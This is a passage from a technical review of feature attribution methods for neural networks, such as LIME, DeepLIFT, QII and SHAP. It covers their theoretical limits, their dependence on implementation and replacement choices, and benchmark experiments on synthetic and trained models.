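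*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) approximates the network by a polynomial and rewrites fourteen methods, including DeepLIFT, as ways of dividing the polynomial's terms among the inputs. A term such as 3x₁² belongs to x₁ alone, so methods should disagree only about terms such as 2x₁x₂, which involve more than one input. The framework still needs a reference, so it doesn't settle the replacement values either. The paper makes an unbiased choice of reference one of its three principles for a good attribution.

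### The limits of LIME's coefficients

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because its samples are random, but they settle down as the number of samples grows. *Explaining the Explainer*, the first of two papers by Garreau and von Luxburg on tabular LIME, derives the limits for a linear model f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. It assumes normally distributed samples, weights them by their actual distance from the input instead of counting the bins that differ, and uses no penalty in the regression. The formula for the limit contains Gaussian integrals but simplifies to

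coefficient of feature j = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it),

where both averages use LIME's weights. If the model ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and so is the coefficient.

The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope aⱼ, but the factor differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of them unused. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, even though the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero but that of x₁ was not.

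The formula shows how a feature that affects the output can get a coefficient of zero. Suppose a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the applicant's value is 0.5, which falls in a bin from 0 to 0.67. With a wide kernel, the samples outside the bin are lower on average than those inside, because the bin lies above the column's mean. With a narrow kernel, the outside average is higher, because the samples just above the bin are closest to 0.5 and carry more weight. For a slope of 1, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.13 at width 1 and 0 at width 0.69, where the two averages are equal. At width 0.4 the coefficient is −0.19, even though increasing the feature always raises the output.

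The default software avoids this cancellation for linear models. Its weights depend only on which bins match, so they don't change the average within a bin or the balance between the other bins. The sign of a coefficient can still mislead. Suppose the four bins of an income column have averages of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $140,000. For someone in the third bin, the average of the other three is about $56,700, so LIME gives her income a negative coefficient even if the model's output rises with income. The coefficient accurately compares her bin with the others, but it doesn't mean that earning more would lower the output.

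Garreau and von Luxburg later extended the analysis to the default software and to other kinds of model. They confirmed that LIME ignores features a linear model doesn't use. They also found artefacts that can make the explanations misleading for models that, like decision trees, divide the inputs into regions and give each region a constant output.

Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limits for text and shows that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that if the model is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, so LIME can come close to a white-box method with only black-box access.

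How many samples LIME needs to reach these limits is less clear. *GLIME* (2023) proves that, for d features and kernel width σ, a number of samples proportional to

d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ × e^(4/σ²) / ε²

is enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limits with high probability. With ten features, the factor 2⁴ᵈ alone is about a trillion, and a narrow kernel raises the number further. This is a sufficient number, and LIME may need far fewer samples. In *Explaining the Explainer*, 20 runs with 1,000 samples each already gave coefficients close to the theoretical values for a linear model of house prices with 13 features.

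### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT uses no random sampling, but its attributions depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that an attribution method should give both networks the same attributions. DeepLIFT doesn't meet this requirement, which they call implementation invariance.

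The two networks below subtract 1 from x₁ at different points:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Both networks compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) when x₁ is at least 1 and output 0 when x₁ is below 1. Both output 1 at the input (3,1) and 0 at the reference (0,0).

In network A, the inner ReLUs pass on changes of 3 and 1 in full. The sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule gives the outer ReLU a multiplier of ½. The attributions are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × ½ = −0.5 for x₂.

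In network B, the ReLU for x₁ rises from 0 to 2 when x₁ rises from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum inside the outer ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. The attributions are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
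| Shapley value, reference (0,0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Network A subtracts the threshold of 1 inside the ReLU that both inputs share, so the threshold reduces both attributions. In network B, the threshold applies only to x₁. The RevealCancel rule gives both networks the same attributions in this example, though its attributions can also depend on how a network groups its terms.

The example also shows that Rescale lacks consistency. Each feature has the same effect in both networks, whichever other features are present, so consistency requires it to receive the same attribution in both.

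Apart from sampling noise, LIME and QII give the same attributions for A and B, because they use only the networks' outputs. Gradients are also the same for both networks, since the chain rule gives the derivative of the function however the network computes it. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same attributions too. DeepLIFT may not, because it multiplies average slopes, and their product can depend on the intermediate steps.

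Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could produce either of two equivalent networks by chance. A network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so different weights can give the same outputs. If a lender retrains its network, a rejected applicant could then receive a different explanation, even if the new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible applicant.

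One defence of DeepLIFT is that a network's internal structure is useful information. Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to changes in their hidden units. At (3,1), reducing the hidden unit for x₁ by a third lowers the output to 0 in network A but only to 1/3 in network B. An engineer who plans to edit or compress a network needs to know about such differences. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also point out that implementation invariance constrains only attributions of algorithms, because attributions of functions satisfy it automatically.

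This defence is stronger for attributions to hidden units than for attributions to inputs. The engineer can't tell from the input attributions (1.5 and −0.5 for one network, 2 and −1 for the other) where each network subtracts the threshold. The applicant wants to know why she got this decision, and the difference between the networks has no bearing on that.

### When one input copies another

QII uses only a model's outputs, so its attributions don't depend on how the network is built. The attributions vary with the values used to replace inputs, and researchers disagree about which values to use when inputs are correlated.

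Suppose a lender's table has two columns that record whether an applicant owns a home, one from the application form and one from a public register. The columns always agree, and half the applicants are homeowners. The model uses only the first column, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For a homeowner at (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the difference of ½ is left to divide between the columns.

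With independent replacement, redrawing x₁ lowers the average output to ½ and redrawing x₂ has no effect, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0. Conditional replacement draws only values consistent with the features still present. Each column's value determines the other's, so each gets 0.25.

Janzing and colleagues use this example to defend independent replacement with an argument from causal theory. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Home ownership may have complicated causes in the world, but the numbers in the two columns directly cause the model's output. They therefore argue that an analyst should measure the effect of one number by setting it by hand, without adjusting the others.

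In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(xₛ) means setting the features in S to the values xₛ, as opposed to merely observing those values. If R is the set of remaining features, the average output after the intervention is

E[ f(X) | do(xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ],

where Xᵣ follows its usual distribution in the data, whatever the values in xₛ. Observing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, but typing a 1 into the second column doesn't change the first. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how the characteristics affect one another in the world.

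The intervention breaks the correlation between S and R but preserves the correlations within R, so it requires joint draws, as in Datta and colleagues' definition of QII. Janzing and colleagues say the QII paper already contains their ideas, at least implicitly. They also conclude that SHAP software was right to use independent replacement, even though Lundberg and Lee presented this as an approximation to the conditional version.

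The main objection to independent replacement is that it relies on off-distribution inputs. Calculating the attributions above requires running the model on (1,0) or (0,1), although no applicant has either combination. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that such combinations could create artefacts in Shapley attributions for deep networks.

The three models below all give 1 to homeowners and 0 to everyone else in the data. They differ only on combinations of input values that never occur, so no test on real applicants could distinguish them.

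| Model | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) | 11 | 0 | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The third model's attributions come mostly from its output of 11 for an applicant who cannot exist. Conditional replacement never runs a model on such an applicant, but it cannot show that the first model ignores the second column.

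Covert and colleagues argue, against Janzing and colleagues, that conditional replacement is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Conditional replacement also lets them interpret removal-based explanations in terms of the information each feature carries.

The causal argument includes a reply to the objection about off-distribution inputs. No person can have the combination (1,0), but anyone can enter those two numbers into the model and read the output. An auditor needs this kind of test to find out whether a lender's model uses a protected characteristic. If x₂ were that characteristic, conditional replacement would give it half the credit even though the model ignores it. The reply justifies testing such inputs, but it doesn't make the resulting outputs relevant to how the model treats real people, as the third model shows.

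LIME's tabular software also uses independent replacement, but unlike QII's joint draws, it does not preserve even the correlations among the replaced features. DeepLIFT never runs the network on a mixture of the input and the reference. In the example, with reference (0,0), it assigns the first model's inputs scores of 1 and 0. How much the problem affects DeepLIFT depends mainly on whether the reference itself is realistic.

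### What an attribution cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a positive attribution doesn't reliably mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter. People often interpret attributions in these ways.

Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the same as summation-to-delta, except that the model's output may be compared with its average output over several references. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

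The theorem has two further assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The sensitivity and specificity of the user's test are the rates at which it gives the right answer under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so under these assumptions no test based on the attributions is guaranteed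 to do better than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the reference is 0 and the input is 3:

- f(x) = x/3 rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 2 at x = 2, then falls to 1 at x = 3.

The outputs of f and g both rise from 0 to 1 between the reference, x = 0, and the input, x = 3, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. A small increase in x from 3 raises f but lowers g. The attribution depends on the difference between the outputs at 0 and 3, but the slope at 3 can take any value, depending on how the model behaves between those points.

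Bilodeau and colleagues show that integrated gradients and the version of SHAP with independent replacement are complete and linear. Shapley QII for one person's score has the same target as that version of SHAP, so the theorem applies to it too.

The argument also extends to DeepLIFT. The models in the proof are sums of single-feature functions, and a network can compute each function in a separate branch. Summation-to-delta then forces DeepLIFT to give each feature the whole change in its own branch, just as a complete and linear method would. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it may still fail because its tabular software also samples far from the input.

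The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. To test a milder case, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the references is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs with a probability between 25% and 50%. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests.

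This doesn't make the attributions wrong as a division of the output, since f and g both rise by 1 between 0 and 3. But it is a mistake to read a contribution as a sensitivity. For example, an applicant who learns that her income contributed 0.3 to her score still doesn't know whether a higher income would increase that score.

Other impossibility results need different assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail to show people close to the decision boundary how to change a decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. In the example with two home-ownership columns, a single attribution for the pair would be 0.5 under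 either kind of replacement, which would avoid the dispute.

Bilodeau and colleagues also identify questions that users can answer reliably. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns an extremely small change, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, a user with black-box access can simply try them. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether an increase of up to δ can change the output by at least ε. If she tests k random values in that range and looks for a change, she will never raise a false alarm, and she will detect a real effect with a probability of at least

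1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ᵏ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five tests have a 92% probability of detecting an effect of one feature. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten such features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 tests to raise the probability of detection above 90%.

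## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The proofs show what can go wrong in the worst case. To measure how accurate attributions are on a particular model, researchers must already know which features matter. They can control the model, by withholding an input from it, choosing a type of model that people can read, or setting a network's weights by hand. Or they can control the data, by making up labels that depend only on certain features and training a network on them, but this works only if the network learns to use those features.

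### Classifiers with and without gender

Datta and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on the Adult income data and on the arrest data. One classifier in each pair received gender as an input and the other did not. They then compared the average QII of gender with four ordinary measures of association between gender and the classifier's decisions. One of these was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. For logistic regression, the results were:

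| Measure | Adult, with gender | Adult, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Jaccard index | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.611 |
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Disparity between the sexes | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Average QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The measures of association barely changed when gender was withheld, because the other columns contain information about it. For a decision tree on the Adult data, the disparity rose from 0.302 to 0.377. An auditor who relied on these measures could not tell which classifier used gender.

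QII's definition guarantees its zeros. The experiment shows that correlation is an unreliable measure of what a classifier uses, but it doesn't rank QII against LIME or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT also gives exactly zero to an input with no connection to the network, and LIME's tabular software, which samples each column independently, should give it a coefficient near zero. Shapley values with conditional replacement could give such an input a nonzero value, for the same reason as in the home-ownership example.

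The experiment also has no known answer for the classifiers that do receive gender, so it cannot show whether their QII values are correct. On the Adult data, these values ranged from 0.012 for a random forest to 0.044 for a kernel SVM.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the measured size of an influence is correct. Datta and colleagues assigned people to ZIP codes at random and made a fraction f of the codes discriminatory. In those codes, every member of a protected group automatically received a negative result. As f grew, the average influence of gender on the Adult classifier's decisions rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status fell because it determined the outcome for fewer people.

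The construction implies a straight line. If gender has an average influence of a in the ordinary ZIP codes and b in the discriminatory ones, its overall influence is about (1 − f)a + fb. QII therefore tracked the amount of discrimination as it should. A simple correlation between gender and the outcome would probably have risen too, so this experiment doesn't distinguish QII from the measures that failed the first experiment.

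### Planting patterns in DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a neural network trained with artificial DNA. The proteins GATA1 and TAL1 regulate genes by binding to short patterns of letters, called motifs. The researchers generated random 200-letter sequences and inserted up to three copies of each protein's motif at random positions. The sequences were divided equally into those with both motifs, only GATA1's, only TAL1's, and neither.

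The network had two convolutional layers, a layer that averages over positions, and one fully connected layer. It learned three tasks at once: predicting whether a sequence contains the GATA1 motif, whether it contains the TAL1 motif, and whether it contains both.

For every test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five stretches that most resembled each motif and added up the attributions of the letters in each stretch. They measured resemblance by a log-odds score, which is high if the stretch is much more likely to come from the motif than from random background letters. A good method should meet these expectations:

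- TAL1's motif gets a high attribution on the TAL1 task and a low one on the GATA1 task, and the reverse holds for GATA1's.
- Closer matches get higher attributions.
- On the task that requires both motifs, both get high attributions, and these are higher when the sequence really contains both.

The comparison included guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU in the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the result by the input's difference from the reference, as they did with the gradient.

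| Method | Main errors |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Credited TAL1's motif on the GATA1 task; did not show that the two motifs work together; overrated some weak matches |
| Gradient × input | Sometimes missed TAL1's motif on the task requiring both; overrated some weak matches |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1's motif on the task requiring both |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Sometimes missed TAL1's motif on the task requiring both |
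| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in every layer | No such misses, but noisier attributions |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer | No such misses, and less noise |

A miss here is a strong match, with a log-odds score above 7, that got a total attribution of zero or less even though the sequence contained both motifs. The misses are consistent with the earlier loan example, because a task that requires both motifs resembles taking the smaller of two amounts, for which Rescale and integrated gradients give all the credit to one input.

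The two methods that multiply a gradient by the input had a different problem with weak matches. Their attributions jumped at a log-odds score of about 7 and then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones. They could therefore give too much credit to a stretch that resembled TAL1's motif by chance, with CAGTTG instead of CAGATG. Attributions from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually.

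RevealCancel's attributions also fell into separate tiers, depending on how many copies of a motif the sequence contained. When there were several, each received a share of the attribution. This is reasonable, because the label depends only on whether the motif is present. But a biologist who looked only for the highest attributions could underrate a motif because the sequence contains several copies of it.

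The simulation supports RevealCancel over Rescale for networks that have to detect combinations, and DeepLIFT over the simpler gradient methods. It doesn't show whether DeepLIFT is better than LIME or QII, because Shrikumar and colleagues compared it only with other methods that use a backward pass. They also checked most of the expectations by looking at plots and gave no overall score.

### Recovering the words a classifier uses

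Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, with 1,600 training and 400 test reviews for each product type. The classifiers used at most ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. They measured recall, the share of these words that appeared in a ten-word explanation.

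LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. Its rivals were ten random words and two other methods:

- Parzen fits a smooth approximation to the classifier over the whole dataset and uses its gradient. Its recall was low overall, probably because a classifier with so many possible words is hard to approximate everywhere at once.
- A greedy method removes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. It did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

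The greedy method fails because of the same problem that led Datta and colleagues to redraw inputs in sets. LIME avoids this problem by switching off many words at once. However, the test favoured LIME in one respect, because the ten-word explanation was long enough to hold every word that mattered. Recall also doesn't penalise irrelevant words in the list, or coefficients with the wrong size or sign.

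The next test by Ribeiro and colleagues did depend on the coefficients. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. A simulated user who saw only LIME's explanation guessed which predictions were trustworthy by removing the same features from the surrogate. The researchers scored these guesses with F1, which is 100 only if the user accepts every trustworthy prediction and no others.

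Across four types of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7, Parzen between 81.7 and 94.3, and the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1. The greedy method was at a disadvantage because it doesn't estimate how much each word contributes, so its simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

In a third test, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten misleading features to the data. Each appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user tried to pick the better forest by looking for the added features in the explanations. LIME led to the right choice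 more often than the greedy method, especially when SP-LIME selected which explanations to show.

These results are good evidence that LIME finds the words a text classifier relies on. But none of the classifiers was a neural network, and LIME was not compared with DeepLIFT or QII.

### When the known answer is a slope

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a larger benchmark, also uses logistic regression as the known model. It compares LIME with Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods, but not with DeepLIFT. The coefficients of each logistic regression are the right answer, and the benchmark measures the rank correlation between them and the attributions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

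| Dataset | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Gradient × input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 1.000 |
| Adult income | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 | 1.000 |
| Heart disease | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.280 | 1.000 |

LIME scores far higher in the benchmark than Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same kind of Shapley values as QII. However, the benchmark treats coefficients as the right answer, and coefficients measure sensitivity rather than contribution. The savings example showed that the two can rank features differently, so a method that computes contributions correctly can get a low score.

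The settings widened the gap. Agarwal and colleagues turned off LIME's bins and made it sample close to the row being explained, so its coefficients estimated slopes. They also ran integrated gradients without its usual multiplication by the difference from the reference, so it gave an average slope, and it scored 1.000 on all four datasets. Kernel SHAP still measured contributions. The comparison shows that LIME can estimate slopes accurately when set up to do so, but not that Kernel SHAP or QII gets contributions wrong.

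The choice of replacement values can cause a similar mismatch. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) generates data from known distributions, which makes it easy to compute conditional averages and, from them, the correct Shapley values for conditional replacement. When features are correlated, QII's results should differ from these values even without estimation error.

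### LIME and DeepLIFT on the same networks

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) compared LIME with Deep SHAP, which here averages DeepLIFT's attributions over 200 references. He created three synthetic classification tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each. In every task, a formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added.

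In the linear task, the class scores are weighted sums of five features. In the sparse nonlinear task, they combine five features through squares, products, sines and cosines. In the interaction task, they combine six features, some of them multiplied together, such as x₀x₁ + x₂ for one class and x₃x₄ + x₅ for another. The remaining 14 or 15 features are irrelevant. Katakam defined the right answer for each feature as the absolute value of the slope of the winning class's formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average.

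For each method, the table shows the average rank correlation with this answer, the share of the top five or six features it found, and the share of its attribution that went to irrelevant features. The figures are averages over four repetitions.

| Task | Method | Rank correlation | Top features found | Share on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
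| | Deep SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Sparse nonlinear | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| | Deep SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Interaction | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| | Deep SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |

LIME was slightly better than Deep SHAP on the linear task by two of the three measures, but clearly worse on the other two tasks. In the interaction task, LIME found 37% of the top six features, not far above the 30% that picking six at random would find.

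A likely reason is the width of LIME's neighbourhood. If x₀ and x₁ vary independently around zero, the product x₀x₁ has no overall trend in either feature, since raising x₀ increases the product when x₁ is positive and decreases it when x₁ is negative. A linear surrogate fitted to samples from the whole range averages these opposing effects and gives both features little weight. A narrower neighbourhood might have helped, but Katakam didn't vary it.

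Errors in the methods only partly explain the low scores. The labels depend on which class has the highest score, so training can determine only the differences between the class scores. In the interaction task, a network could subtract x₃x₄ + x₅ from all three class scores without changing any prediction. Its score for the first class would then depend on x₃, x₄ and x₅, and an accurate attribution would reflect this, but the planted answer gives them zero.

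The networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training data despite the noise in the labels, so they must have memorised some quirks of the training rows, possibly using the irrelevant features. Katakam excludes misclassified rows from the scores because the network may have used irrelevant features there, but it may have used them on correctly classified rows too.

This matters for Katakam's own method, which assigned the smallest share to irrelevant features in all three tasks. The method filters out directions in which the network's gradient is usually small across the training data. This filtering removes noise but could also hide an irrelevant feature that the network used for a particular row. The doubt affects the comparison between LIME and Deep SHAP less, because both explained the same networks and the gap on the nonlinear tasks was large.

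### Whether the network uses the planted features

All tests with planted data share this weakness. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with labels that depend only on features A and B, where A is correlated with C and B with D. A network trained on such data may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution method that correctly attributes the network's output to C and D would then fail the test, while one that incorrectly attributes it to A and B would pass.

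They try to solve the problem with a data generator that makes well-separated clusters of rows with independent features. The label in each cluster depends on a subset of features chosen at random for that cluster. They argue that the most accurate possible model must use the chosen features in every cluster.

The guarantee doesn't cover models that fall short of the highest possible accuracy. On this data, the network reached 90.3% and the logistic regression 81.8%. Logistic regression uses the same coefficients for every cluster, so it cannot match a different planted answer in each.

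Even a model with the highest possible accuracy has to identify which cluster a row belongs to. The generator separates the clusters by shifting each one along a feature, and the model may need that feature even if the cluster's labelling rule doesn't use it. A small change to the feature leaves the row in its cluster, so the output's slope with respect to the feature can be zero. Redrawing the feature from the whole dataset, as QII does, would often move the row away from its cluster and change the output. The planted answer can therefore be used to test sensitivities but not contributions.

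Setting the weights by hand removes the doubt about what the network learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, pair artificial datasets with small handmade networks that have perfect accuracy on them. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. Several of them target weaknesses that follow from the rules of the three methods:

- **Cancellation.** One feature can cancel another's effect. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if she has just taken a drug against fever. Rescale can mislead in such cases, and RevealCancel was designed for them.
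- **Meaningful zeros.** A heart rate of zero is highly informative, but DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference must give it an attribution of zero. QII would compare it with the heart rates of other patients.
- **Shared effects.** Some features raise every class's logit equally. DeepLIFT needs its correction for the average over classes here, while QII gives these features no credit if the user explains the probabilities.

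The right answer is known for handmade networks, but they are much simpler than trained ones, so an explanation method that succeeds on them may still fail in practice. Lee and colleagues also supply trained versions of their networks for comparison.

Knowing exactly how a network works doesn't always determine what the attributions should be. Another of their tests uses a continuous feature whose weight depends on a category, such as a salary that counts differently for older and younger applicants. Suppose the weight is 1 for younger applicants and 3 for older ones, and an older applicant has a salary of 2, so her score is 6. Relative to a younger applicant with no salary, the Shapley values are 4 for salary and 2 for age group. Someone who regards age group as merely setting the weight would give all 6 to salary. Both answers describe the network correctly, so the designers of a benchmark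 have to choose between them before they can score any method.

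## Experiments on trained networks

Nobody knows the right attributions for a network trained on real photographs or patient records, but researchers can check whether attributions predict how the network behaves. If certain pixels made a network classify an image as an 8, erasing them should lower the network's score for 8. Most experiments on trained networks are removal tests of this kind.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

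Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by using attributions to choose which pixels to erase. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the 3 from its attribution for the 8. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the image's 784.

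The score was the change in the log-odds of the new digit against the old one. For an 8 changed into a 3, the log-odds are log(p₃/p₈), where p₃ and p₈ are the network's probabilities for the two digits. After a softmax, this equals the logit for 3 minus the logit for 8. If erasing pixels changes the logits for 3 and 8 from 4 and 12 to 9 and 5, the log-odds rise from −8 to +4, so the score is 12.

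Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds more than gradient × input, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. Using the Rescale rule in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggested to Shrikumar and colleagues that saturation is uncommon on these images. DeepLIFT's advantage here therefore probably came from treating positive and negative contributions separately, not from solving the saturation problem.

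The test suits DeepLIFT because erasing a pixel sets it to the background value, which is also the reference. If the network were linear, the attributions would predict the change in log-odds exactly. Digits are also unusually easy to edit realistically. An 8 without part of its left side can look like a real 3, but a photograph missing a fifth of its pixels doesn't resemble anything in the training data.

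Lundberg and Lee repeated the test with LIME and Kernel SHAP, using the same network and 20 images of an 8. They compared both with the original DeepLIFT and the newer version with RevealCancel, and again erased 20% of the pixels to turn each 8 into a 3. They report that methods closer to Shapley values changed the log-odds more. This supports Kernel SHAP over LIME, and RevealCancel over the original DeepLIFT.

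The comparison is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. LIME normally treats patches of pixels as features, but Lundberg and Lee changed it to treat every pixel as a separate feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP also explained the network's final output, while DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the logits. If erasing a few pixels lowers the probability of an 8 from 0.9999 to 0.999, the probability barely changes, but the log-odds of an 8 against all other digits fall by 2.3. A method that explains probabilities can easily miss pixels that matter for a score in log-odds. This difference affected LIME and Kernel SHAP equally, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

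DeepLIFT also needs far less computation. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 50,000 samples per image, or about 64 per pixel, while DeepLIFT needs only a few passes through the network.

### Predicting the effect of many removals

A removal test like the one on digits mostly checks whether the most important pixels rank highest. Ancona and colleagues introduced a stricter measure called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in the output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta.

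In the approval network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1,1), DeepLIFT satisfies the property only for n = 2, and one-at-a-time removal only for n = 1:

| Inputs set to zero | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by DeepLIFT | Fall predicted by one-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No method can predict the change in output exactly for every n on a nonlinear network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs and varied n from one feature to about 80% of the features. Correlation ignores scale, so attributions that were all twice the correct size would score as well as correct ones.

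One-at-a-time removal did best for n = 1, as it must, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were better at capturing the joint effect of many features. How well they did depended on the type of network:

| Network and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple networks for digits and small photographs | DeepLIFT with Rescale stayed close to integrated gradients |
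| Inception V3, a large network for photographs | All gradient-based methods often got the sign of an effect wrong |
| Shallow fully connected network for film reviews | All methods agreed, with correlations near the maximum for almost every n |
| LSTM for film reviews | DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients |

The shallow review network was nearly linear, because each word affected the output almost independently of the others, so the choice of method hardly mattered. The LSTM result comes from the problem with products described earlier. The Inception V3 result is the most worrying for people who explain large image classifiers, because if the signs are unreliable, a heatmap with red for supporting pixels and blue for opposing ones may be mostly noise at the level of single pixels.

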